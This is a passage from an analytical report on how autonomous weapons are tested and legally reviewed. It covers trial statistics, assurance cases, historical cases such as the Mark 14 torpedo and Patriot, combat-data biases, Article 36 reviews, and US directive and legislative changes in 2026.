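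Earlier evidence can still be valuable. The paired runs that testers use to correct a simulation can help them decide how much weight to give it, as long as they decide before they see the new results. They should also publish the limit from the live runs alone, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion came from the prior. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) notes that training an AI model repeatedly on the same data may produce different models, which is a reason to be careful with evidence from earlier versions of a weapon.

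### The assurance case

Some evidence, such as an analysis of what happens when a sensor breaks, doesn't fit into a statistical formula. An assurance case combines all the evidence, statistical or not, in a structured argument. Its writers start with a broad claim, divide it into narrower ones, and link each of those to evidence. They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

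For example, an army might claim that a drone approved to attack tanks in a particular valley will not attack civilians there:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It stays inside the valley | Flights under jamming | The enemy has stronger jammers |
| It attacks only tanks | Runs with tanks, trucks and buses | All the runs took place in summer |
| It breaks off if people approach | Runs with role-players | Every role-player walked upright |
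| A separate monitor blocks attacks in unapproved conditions | Runs with planted faults | The monitor uses the same camera as the drone |

The broad claim could be false even if all four claims are true, because none of them covers the case where a family is already sheltering behind a tank when the drone arrives. A missing claim is harder to notice than weak evidence because nothing in the argument draws attention to it.

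Doubts can also add up in a long argument. If a case depends on 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36 per cent. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence in a case is hard to determine, especially when parts of it rest on subjective judgement. People who want the weapon approved may also too easily dismiss defeaters, which are reasons the case could be wrong, so an independent team should try to find flaws in the argument.

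Engineers already rely on such arguments for explosives, and Sparrow and colleagues add that there are procedures for establishing the safety of flight and medical devices without exhaustive tests. The comparison with explosives is weaker for a learned target recogniser, because engineers understand the chemistry of explosives but may have no comparable theory to predict what the recogniser will do.

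### Can safeguards reduce the number of trials?

The figure of three million trials is based on the assumption that testers learn only from the weapon's final decisions. Armies can improve on that approach by giving the weapon a narrow task, adding safeguards and making it hold fire in uncertain cases.

A narrow task leaves less to test. Sparrow and colleagues argue that machines that decide by comparing a few sensor readings with fixed limits, as anti-lock brakes do, needn't pose new testing problems. An interceptor that fires only at small objects approaching a ship at twice the speed of sound is much closer to such a machine than a drone searching a town is.

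Safeguards let testers divide a rare event into less rare ones. Suppose the drone in the valley can attack a civilian vehicle only if three things happen: such a vehicle enters the area, the recogniser labels it a tank, and the separate monitor fails to block the attack. If each has at most a 1 in 100 chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is at most 1 in a million. Testers could support the second and third figures with 299 failure-free trials each, 598 in total, and estimate the first from intelligence about local traffic. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence to certify a weapon that has a validated monitor of this kind.

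This is a strong reply, and it is probably the only practical way to support a claim about very rare errors. But the saving disappears quickly if the safeguards fail together. When two safeguards each fail with probability p and their failures have a correlation r:

chance that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the recogniser and the monitor each fail with probability p = 0.01 and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail once in 10,000 trials. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about once in 900. Snow could easily cause such a correlation if both use a camera. Testers can check for it by collecting scenes that the recogniser got wrong and testing the monitor on only those. Planting a false label in an easy scene is quicker, but the monitor may catch that error more easily.

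An enemy makes the multiplication even less reliable, because the 1 in 100 chance that a civilian vehicle enters the valley no longer holds if the enemy sends one in on purpose. The army also has to keep the task narrow after the trials and not use the drone in the next valley, where people still live.

A weapon can hold fire when uncertain only if its software can detect that uncertainty. The recogniser that was 90 per cent confident but right only about a quarter of the time would not have triggered this safeguard. Holding fire must also be safe, but an interceptor that does so may let a missile hit the ship.

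### How low is low enough?

All these calculations require a maximum acceptable rate of mistaken engagements, and there appears to be no agreed figure for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's manual ties the amount of operational testing to the risk, and under it developers retrain a model until it meets the programme's performance requirements. For now the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, because test procedures for them aren't mature.

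*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found no specific standards for continuously verifying autonomous weapons. The US National Academies ask what level of testing is necessary and sufficient for military AI, and expect the answer to differ considerably from the answer for other systems. To set a common limit, governments would also have to agree on which weapons it covers, but Just Security describes continuing disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

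A single limit on the error rate might not be very useful, because the harm also depends on how often an army uses the weapon. An army could instead decide how many mistaken engagements it would accept over a whole campaign and calculate the number of trials from that. If it expects 10,000 encounters with civilians and will accept an average of no more than one mistake, it has to rule out an error rate above 0.01 per cent, which takes 29,956 independent trials without a mistake.

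## How well have trials predicted performance in war?

Even 29,956 trials without a failure would provide little assurance if the weapon behaved differently in war. Few weapons have public records of both their trials and their performance in combat. Those that do are a biased sample, because a weapon that kills its own side prompts an inquiry and one that works as expected usually doesn't.

No weapon with a learned target recogniser appears to have records from both trials and war, so the comparison must use older or simpler weapons. Of the four in the table, only Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can select and attack targets on its own.

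| Weapon | In trials | In combat | Did the trials give a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo | Ran at the set depth, according to its instruments | Ran too deep and often failed to explode properly | A few, which the US Navy misread or only partly acted on |
| Patriot, 2003 | Sometimes misclassified what it was tracking | Shot down two friendly aircraft | Yes, but the fault remained |
| Uran-9 ground robot | Drove and fired on open ground | Lost contact with its operators among buildings | Only about its cannon |
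| JDAM guided bomb | Met its accuracy requirements | 98 per cent hit their targets | Accuracy held up, so there was nothing to warn of |

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the US Navy had fired many times on a range at Newport, Rhode Island. Each torpedo came with a log of its test runs, but the recorded depths were wrong. According to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, an official naval history, the torpedo controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, but its sensor sat where the flow along the hull altered that pressure. The instrument that recorded depth for the testers had the same problem, so its readings agreed with the faulty sensor's.

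A small disturbance in the flow of water past the sensor was enough to make the torpedo run too deep. At the torpedo's top speed of 46 knots, the pressure of the oncoming water is about 290 kilopascals. If the flow lowered the pressure at the sensor by a tenth of that, the torpedo would behave as if it were 10 feet shallower than it was and dive to compensate, an error that a test in still water would not have revealed.

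Tests missed another cause of the depth error because the test head did not match the warhead. Testers replaced the warhead with a head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it floated and they could recover it. The Navy then raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds without changing the test head to match. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either, and nobody checked how far under they went. Engineers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which showed the true depth more directly, but when the nets and the depth recorder disagreed, they believed the recorder.

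The torpedo's magnetic exploder had even less live testing. It was supposed to detonate beneath a ship when it sensed the hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots at an old submarine, one of which worked. The official history mentions only the success, in May 1926, but a photograph caption in Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* records a failure the same month. One success in two shots is compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 99 per cent. The Navy did no more destructive tests before the war, and did most of its other testing at a single magnetic latitude.

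The Navy had warnings of torpedo problems. In 1938 half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned off California, and many came up covered in mud from the bottom, 90 feet down. The investigating officer gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. A year later a physicist found four causes of premature explosions and reported that the engineers weren't testing the exploder properly. The Navy ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

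Combat then exposed the faults one at a time, because each had hidden the next. After submarine captains complained, the Navy fired torpedoes through nets in the summer of 1942 and found that they ran 10 feet too deep on average. Once crews set them shallower to compensate, premature explosions became noticeable. Commanders switched off the magnetic device in 1943, which left the torpedoes relying on contact to explode, and many failed to go off when they hit. Submariners fired some into a cliff and found that a direct hit could cause too much friction for the firing pin to work.

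According to the Naval Undersea Museum, the Mark 14 torpedo became the most effective American naval weapon of the war once engineers had fixed its exploders. Engineers could have run tests with nets and a cliff before the war, so better surrogate trials would probably have found most of the torpedo's faults. The head of the responsible bureau apparently agreed, since he ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

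### Patriot's errors in two wars

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In a 2017 CNAS report, John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, describes it as one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

The Register (2004) reports that later analysis cut Patriot's supposed success rate against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War from 40–50 per cent to 5–10 per cent. In the worst failure, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia didn't intercept a Scud that killed 28 Americans. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and rounding made each tenth too short by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the clock was off by 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

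The error would have been only about 50 metres after eight hours. A trial in which the crew restarted the computer every morning could have included hundreds of successful interceptions without revealing the fault. To find it, testers needed to run the system for as long as a real deployment, as well as reproduce the missile.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. The board called this a substantial success but noted that the missiles were relatively slow and didn't break up in flight as the Scuds had.

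The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the US Army didn't fully explain why Patriot had failed to target several other missiles. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes an analyst who counted 23 Iraqi launches in the Army's report. A success rate of nine out of nine and one of nine out of 23 launches could both be accurate, since some missiles fell where nobody needed defending. But a forecast of one rate shouldn't be counted as correct because it matches the other.

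Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. It had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the system had already misclassified objects it tracked in a series of operational tests, but later software upgrades didn't fully correct the problem and operators' training didn't cover it. The Defense Science Board adds that the radio system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

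The US Army had assumed that operators would catch the computer's errors, but according to Hawley, testers never checked this. The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system. The trials identified the computer's fault but not the weakness of relying on operators to correct it.

The two losses were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, but there were 41,000 coalition flights, so the rate per flight was only one in 20,500. At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one such shooting. Testers didn't need to see one, however, because they had already seen misclassified tracks and failed identification, which are much more common and can lead to a shooting when they coincide.

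After the war, the US Army tested new software intended to fix these problems. Similar mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Hawley cautions that poor crew training threatened the test's validity, so the new software may have been better than it looked. The request to release the software took little account of the human errors seen in the test.

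### A Russian robot among buildings

The Uran-9 is a Russian ground robot the size of a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon. Operators control it remotely, so its record is evidence about its radio links and machinery but has little bearing on autonomous targeting. Russia published videos of it on a test range and then sent it to Syria.

According to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute told a conference that the robot was designed to work up to 3 kilometres from its operators but managed only 300 to 500 metres among low buildings. The researcher also said that operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, and that its cannon fired late or not at all and couldn't fire while the robot was moving.

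The range in the video was a large field with few obstacles, so buildings couldn't have blocked the signal. The cannon's limitation was easier to foresee, because the robot in the video fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stationary, as Bendett noticed afterwards. The comparison is incomplete, because Russia hasn't published its trial data, and promotional footage may leave out failures that the testers knew about.

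### A guided bomb that worked as tested

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that lets an ordinary bomb steer itself to coordinates. People choose the coordinates, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. In an early set of trials in 1998, a B-52 bomber and an F/A-18 fighter successfully released 15 of the bombs, and the weapon met its accuracy requirements.

The US Air Force first used the JDAM in the 1999 war over Kosovo. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The JDAM Revolution* (2006) cites after-action reports that 98 per cent of the 652 bombs hit their targets. Fifteen trial releases without a miss were too few to predict that figure, since they are compatible with a miss rate of up to 18 per cent. But the trials had correctly indicated that the bomb was accurate, even though that early set used different aircraft from the B-2s that dropped it in the war.

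The forecast probably held because the task barely changed. A bomb aimed at coordinates falls the same way in Serbia as on an American range, and it doesn't have to recognise anything. Bad weather made little difference because the kit uses satellite positioning and motion sensors instead of a camera. The enemy could have interfered with the satellite signal, but the bomb could still steer by its motion sensors. Half of the bombs land within about 40 feet of the coordinates with satellite positioning, compared with about 100 feet with the motion sensors alone. Iraq tried jamming in 2003, with little effect.

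Five of these bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken its location for that of an arms agency. The accuracy trials had measured only how close a bomb lands to its coordinates, and by that measure the attack was a success. The trials did not test the planners' work, part of which an autonomous weapon would take over.

The trials also showed that an accurate weapon can still be a burden to its users. Operational testers judged the 2,000-pound version effective but "not suitable" because its containers were fragile, its reliability was poor and mission planning was slow.

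### A comparison across many systems

DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2004* (2004) provides broader evidence than individual cases can by comparing developmental and operational tests. Reliability appeared to be two to four times worse in operational tests, and sometimes more than ten times worse. For example, a radar that ran for 400 hours between breakdowns in developmental testing might run for only 100 to 200 hours when typical users operated it in more realistic conditions. The office concluded that developmental tests give a false impression of quality.

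It also cites a finding from 2000 that 80 per cent of the systems brought to operational testing achieved less than half of their required reliability. These figures are old and concern breakdowns, so they can't be used to estimate how much a modern weapon's targeting accuracy would fall. They also compare one kind of trial with another, so they don't show whether performance drops again between the operational test and war.

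### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Some militaries skip part of the trial sequence and test weapons in combat. During the Kosovo war, the US Air Force took JDAM kits from its test stock and sent them to the bombers. Ukraine reportedly relied much more heavily on combat testing for autonomous drones in about mid-2024.

The story comes from a New Scientist interview, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates to 10 June 2026. The only named source, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then attacked whatever they found. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his present company didn't take part, though he claims first-hand knowledge of the test. The Ukrainian government hasn't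 confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

Nobody watched the attacks, because the drones had no link to their operators. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

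If this account is accurate, the software could find and destroy something at a real front without help, but we can't calculate a success rate from it. Three drones may have hit three targets, or one drone may have hit a truck with two men beside it. The other drones may have crashed, hit wreckage or killed somebody the later flight didn't find. Artillery may also have caused some of the damage.

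The event is still weaker evidence about mistaken engagements, since the drones weren't meant to spare anyone. No one appears to have published a list of who was in the area beforehand, so a lack of civilian deaths might only mean that the drones passed no civilians.

Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in how people interpret the test. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. That doesn't make his account false, and he was admitting to something many people find abhorrent. One academic concluded that the attack must have shown that keeping humans involved is more effective militarily. But the published account doesn't compare the attack with one by piloted drones, and the ban could equally explain why no second test has come to light.

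### What battlefield data leave out

Combat data are attractive because the enemy, the fear and the weather are real. Ukraine now gives more than 100 companies access to combat footage of aerial targets, taken by day and night with several kinds of sensor, according to Tom's Hardware. Such footage could remove much of the mismatch between training data and conditions at the front.

Well-documented attacks may differ from the rest. Suppose a weapon makes 100 attacks and the army receives video of 60. The video shows that 54 of the 60, or 90 per cent, hit lawful targets. In the other 40 attacks, jamming cut off the video and made the weapon less accurate, so only 20 hit lawful targets. The true rate is 74 per cent, but the army sees 90 per cent. If it knows nothing about the missing 40, it can conclude only that the true rate is between 54 and 94 per cent.

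The Mark 14 torpedo shows how misleading combat reports can be. A report from the Pacific submarine command in mid-1943 listed only nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, although duds were a serious problem. Submariners believed that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded too early, while the bureau that designed them used combat reports to calculate a rate of no more than 2 per cent. A premature explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. The designers were judging their own work, and the more flattering figures gave them a reason to delay.

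Combat also lacks controls. Some submarine captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same area reported less than 10 per cent. The difference could reflect skill, luck, worse targets or optimistic reporting. The Defense Science Board investigated the Patriot incidents but often had too little data to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

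Combat revealed that something was wrong with the torpedo, and controlled trials then identified the cause. Both were needed, because the captains couldn't see a firing pin jam and the engineers didn't know to look for it until ships failed to sink. An army that plans to learn from combat therefore needs to keep a test range available to reproduce each suspected failure with everything else held constant.

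### Staged fielding and incident reports

In staged fielding, an army introduces a weapon gradually. It might begin with a few copies attacking only warships in open water, with a person able to stop each attack. If the results are good, it allows more copies, then more kinds of target, then less supervision. At each stage, the army needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop.

Armies already do something similar, perhaps more by habit than by design. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that most weapons then able to find and attack targets on their own were defensive and worked under human supervision. The exceptions were loitering weapons, which circle an area until they find a target. People set the area, time and type of target for these weapons beforehand.

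The Patriot missile system entered service in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft, then took on ballistic missiles and gradually became more automated. Hawley argues that the methods for assessing its operators didn't keep up with these changes. Good performance in one role is weak evidence of good performance in the next, so a system needs new trials each time its role expands.

Early fielding can also come with an independent report. In September 2011, a month before the expected fielding decision, DOT&E published one on a bomb that the US Air Force urgently wanted for reducing collateral damage. DOT&E judged the bomb effective after ground and flight tests. This is a reasonable compromise when troops need a weapon quickly, but it is riskier when there is no fixed standard to meet. DOT&E describes an approach to American missile defence in which assessments of what each version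 could do replaced the traditional comparison with users' requirements.

Incident reporting is meant to reveal what trials miss. For an autonomous weapon, a useful report would include the software version, the sensor images, the label the software chose and what investigators later found on the ground. Evaluators also need the number of attacks without incident, because ten mistakes in 100 attacks are far worse than ten in 10,000. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may leave few logs or videos. An onboard recorder wouldn't help if it were destroyed with the drone, so the drone would have to send its records to another aircraft before impact.

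Public databases are no substitute for verified combat records. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the Ukrainian event the "first confirmed instance" of its kind in an AI-generated summary. The many outlets that covered the story were repeating one man's account, so the number of reports adds no evidence that it happened.

### Who bears the risk?

DOT&E objects to evaluating equipment through combat because troops receive it before anyone can adequately describe its limitations. Civilians are in a worse position than soldiers, who can at least receive warnings and training and whose own side has an interest in protecting them. Civilians in the war zone don't know that a trial is taking place, can't withdraw from it and gain nothing if the next version is better, conditions that would make a medical trial plainly unethical.

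Poor detection makes the cost higher than it may appear. Suppose an army will withdraw the weapon as soon as it learns of one mistaken engagement. If each mistake has the same independent chance of coming to light, then:

average number of mistakes before withdrawal = 1 ÷ chance of detecting each mistake

If investigators detect one mistake in five, an average of five will happen before the army withdraws the weapon. A lower error rate doesn't change this number but spreads the mistakes over more attacks, about 250 at an error rate of 2 per cent and about 2,500 at 0.2 per cent. Better trials can make mistakes rarer, but only better investigation reduces the number that happen before the weapon is withdrawn.

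Defenders of staged fielding can reply that the war will go on anyway. If the army would otherwise shell the same village, a new weapon that kills fewer civilians may be worth using before anyone is certain about it. Refusing to learn from its use would also leave later victims exposed to faults that somebody could have found. This is a good argument when the weapon replaces something worse and surrogate trials already suggest that it is safer. It doesn't justify ordering drones to destroy everything to see what happens.

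The army also shouldn't be the only judge of whether the experiment is going well. Residents often know who died in a strike when the attacker doesn't. If residents could report deaths to investigators outside the army and the manufacturer, each mistake would be more likely to be detected. If the chance of detection rose from one in five to one in two, the average number of mistakes before withdrawal would fall from five to two.

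## How do legal weapons reviews use trial evidence?

Before an army uses a new weapon in war, its lawyers are supposed to decide whether using it would be legal. The weapon usually has no combat record at that point, so lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon depend heavily on surrogate trials. The trials give them error rates, but no treaty sets the rate at which a weapon becomes illegal.

### What Article 36 requires

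Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, India and Israel haven't joined, but the American military has required legal reviews under its own rules since 1974.

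Because the article covers acquiring weapons as well as developing them, a country that buys a drone has to review it even if the seller's government already has. The buyer may have only the seller's test data, gathered in the seller's climate and against targets the seller chose.

The lawyer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. The lawyer then asks whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. For a rifle, the review can nearly stop there, because the soldier chooses whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so many lawyers argue that the review must also consider whether an army can use the weapon within the rules on targeting, which takes far more evidence from trials.

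Article 36 doesn't require a particular test method, a minimum number of trials or an outside inspector. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to the reviews advises lawyers to consider accuracy and failure rates, but it isn't binding. States don't have to publish their reviews, and perhaps twenty are publicly known to conduct them regularly.

### From the test report to a legal opinion

Suppose an army wants a drone that circles for up to 20 minutes and attacks armoured vehicles in daylight, inside an area an operator has drawn on a map. The lawyer reviewing it first confirms this stated use, the software version, the camera and the warhead. Lawyers generally judge a weapon's normal, expected use, and they don't have to foresee every way somebody might misuse it.

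According to the test report, the drone encountered 300 armoured vehicles and attacked 276 of them. It also encountered 300 trucks, buses and tractors, and attacked six. Five of those six mistakes happened in the 50 runs with tractors, and the other in the remaining 250 runs. No crew surrendered during the trial.

| Finding in the report | Legal question | What the lawyer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
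| The drone attacked 92% of armoured vehicles | How much military advantage does it offer? | Little, since sparing a tank breaks no rule |
| It attacked 2% of other vehicles | Is it indiscriminate? | How many mistakes are too many |
| It attacked 10% of tractors | Does the answer depend on the place? | Whether to forbid its use over farmland |
| No crew surrendered | Would it attack people who have given up? | Whether to refuse, restrict or ask for more trials |

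Error rates are hard to use in a legal review because they can't by themselves establish whether a weapon is legal. An error rate of 2 per cent doesn't make a weapon illegal, since armies lawfully fire unguided shells that miss far more often, but the effect of the weapon's errors still depends on who is nearby.

International judges have faced a similar problem when assessing artillery attacks after the fact. In 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb and killed seven people. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that a rocket fired from its maximum range, about 50 kilometres, could miss by roughly a kilometre in any direction. In 2007 it held that the Orkan was an indiscriminate weapon that couldn't hit specific targets at the range used, and that its use in a densely populated area would cause severe casualties. Judges in another case treated shells that landed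 within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and used the more distant impacts as evidence of unlawful attacks. The appeal judges rejected this standard in 2012 because the trial judges hadn't explained how they derived it from the evidence.

A weapons lawyer can follow the reasoning about Zagreb and ask what the drone's errors would mean in particular places:

| Place | Armoured vehicles | Tractors | Other civilian vehicles | Expected attacks on civilian vehicles | Share of all attacks |
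|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming valley | 5 | 20 | 180 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Desert road | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.04 | 1% |

The same test report supports a refusal for the valley and perhaps an approval for the desert. Article 36 allows for this, since it covers weapons whose use would be illegal in only some circumstances. The lawyer might therefore approve the drone only for daytime use in deserts with the tested software. Because the trials didn't include surrenders, the lawyer could ask for another 60 runs in which crews climb out with their hands up, and withhold approval until the results arrive.

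Each condition also needs evidence. "Not over farmland" works if the drone's map is accurate and the drone stays in position when an enemy jams its navigation, and testers can check both. "Not where civilians are likely to be present" is a sensible order to a commander, but it transfers the difficult judgement to the commander, whose performance nobody tested.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy that supplies the most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon, adds two further checks to the legal review. One is realistic developmental and operational testing, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The other is approval by senior officials, who look at the weapon twice:

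| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify about testing and law |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Plans for realistic tests, and a preliminary legal review |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Performance under realistic conditions, a monitoring system, and a completed legal review |

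A Department of Defense directive ties the required standard of testing to the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a weapon that could mistakenly hit a crowd needs stronger evidence than one that could mistakenly hit a buoy. The directive puts an under secretary in charge of efforts to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no figures.

An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or things that commanders or operators didn't intend to attack, or one that causes unacceptable collateral damage. This is not quite the same as a mistaken engagement. If a commander wrongly believes that a school is a barracks and the drone hits it as ordered, the attack is intended even though the target is unlawful. An unintended attack may also be lawful, for example if a drone strays and destroys a different enemy tank. A lawyer who receives a count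 of unintended engagements has to find out how the testers scored both kinds of case.

Some autonomous weapons don't need senior approval. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, when there is little time to react. A new system like Patriot would probably qualify, although Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The new system would still need the tests and the legal review.

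Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, provided that nobody intends them to operate in an autonomous mode. This exemption can be hard to apply. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The original order covered the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search for the tanks one by one. If they do, trials against an intact formation provide little evidence about that search.

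After the first operational test, the directive requires any change to be tested to confirm that safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. A weapon also needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. The officials have to judge what is substantial. Before fielding, they must also see proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct bad behaviour. Quick reprogramming is useful, but it will tend to produce more versions to test.

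The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals in an urgent case. As worded, the waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing or the services' duty to conduct legal reviews, so an army couldn't properly use it to field an untested weapon.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (Office of the Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), one purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

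No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the update weakens the testing rules. The 2023 text still applies unless it has been replaced.

Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that shorter testing or weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in allied countries. Those countries might then refuse to host American forces or let American aircraft fly through their airspace. He also asked whether the department had studied the possibility that an enemy would deliberately provoke such an incident. Ordinary trials with cooperative role-players can't test that possibility, which is a good argument for using red teams. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that he had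 received no reply.

The directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean that a person approves each attack. But a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The difference determines whether testers should measure the software alone or together with its operator.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is fair for weapons that miss or break down, since soldiers suffer from those themselves. But soldiers have less direct experience of errors that kill only civilians, and may never learn of them.

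Supporters of faster fielding argue that slow approval also leads to deaths. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months and that the rules must account for what adversaries are doing. The argument is strongest for weapons that shoot down drones, because troops need protection now and the targets are machines. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A memo on counter-drone guidance is also aimed at lengthy approval processes (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

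The pressure now extends well beyond counter-drone weapons. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the forces, and its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). An interceptor that fires at small drones over a desert base may need only a short set of trials, but that is a poor reason to shorten the trials of a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

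Better testing can also speed up approval. An army that keeps a range ready, stores old scenarios and reruns them automatically after each update could approve a safe change in days. Rounds's point about policy also applies to test results. If the technology changes every six months, last year's report may not describe the current weapon.

### Congress and the testing rules

Several senators tried to put the testing rules into the defence bill for fiscal 2027 because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's text would make the directive's review process law and set criteria for testing. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

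The main provision was Section 1647. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says that it would require tests in realistic environments, a review of the risks to "nontargets" during design, another before fielding, and an updated legal review. The House bill was less specific. It would order the Pentagon to add testing requirements to the directive but let it decide what they should be. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says that the House committee also wanted the directive to cover mission planning, which could extend it to software that draws up target lists but does not fire weapons.

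Individual senators had proposed tougher tests:

- Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only for a weapon whose error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators.
- Adam Schiff's would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence.
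- Mark Kelly's, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require retesting after any significant software update or change of environment. The Pentagon's operational test office would have 18 months to publish test standards.

Slotkin's rule sets a number where weapons law has none, but what that number means depends on which operators the army chooses and how it tests them. Schiff's rule directly addresses the lawyer's problem, though in practice the realistic civilians it calls for would have to be role-players. Just Security observes that the bills do little to define what a successful test should demonstrate. A weapon could pass on technical performance and military usefulness without anyone measuring its effect on civilians.

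*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Senate committee's bill with the one the full House had passed by mid-October. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The research title of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sections on a repository for test and evaluation, regional test hubs, an alternative testing pathway for some programmes, and corridors for testing small drones. These could make trials easier to run and their results easier to find. They don't show whether the rules in Section 1647 survived the negotiations, which matters more for legal reviews.

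### Who checks the testers?

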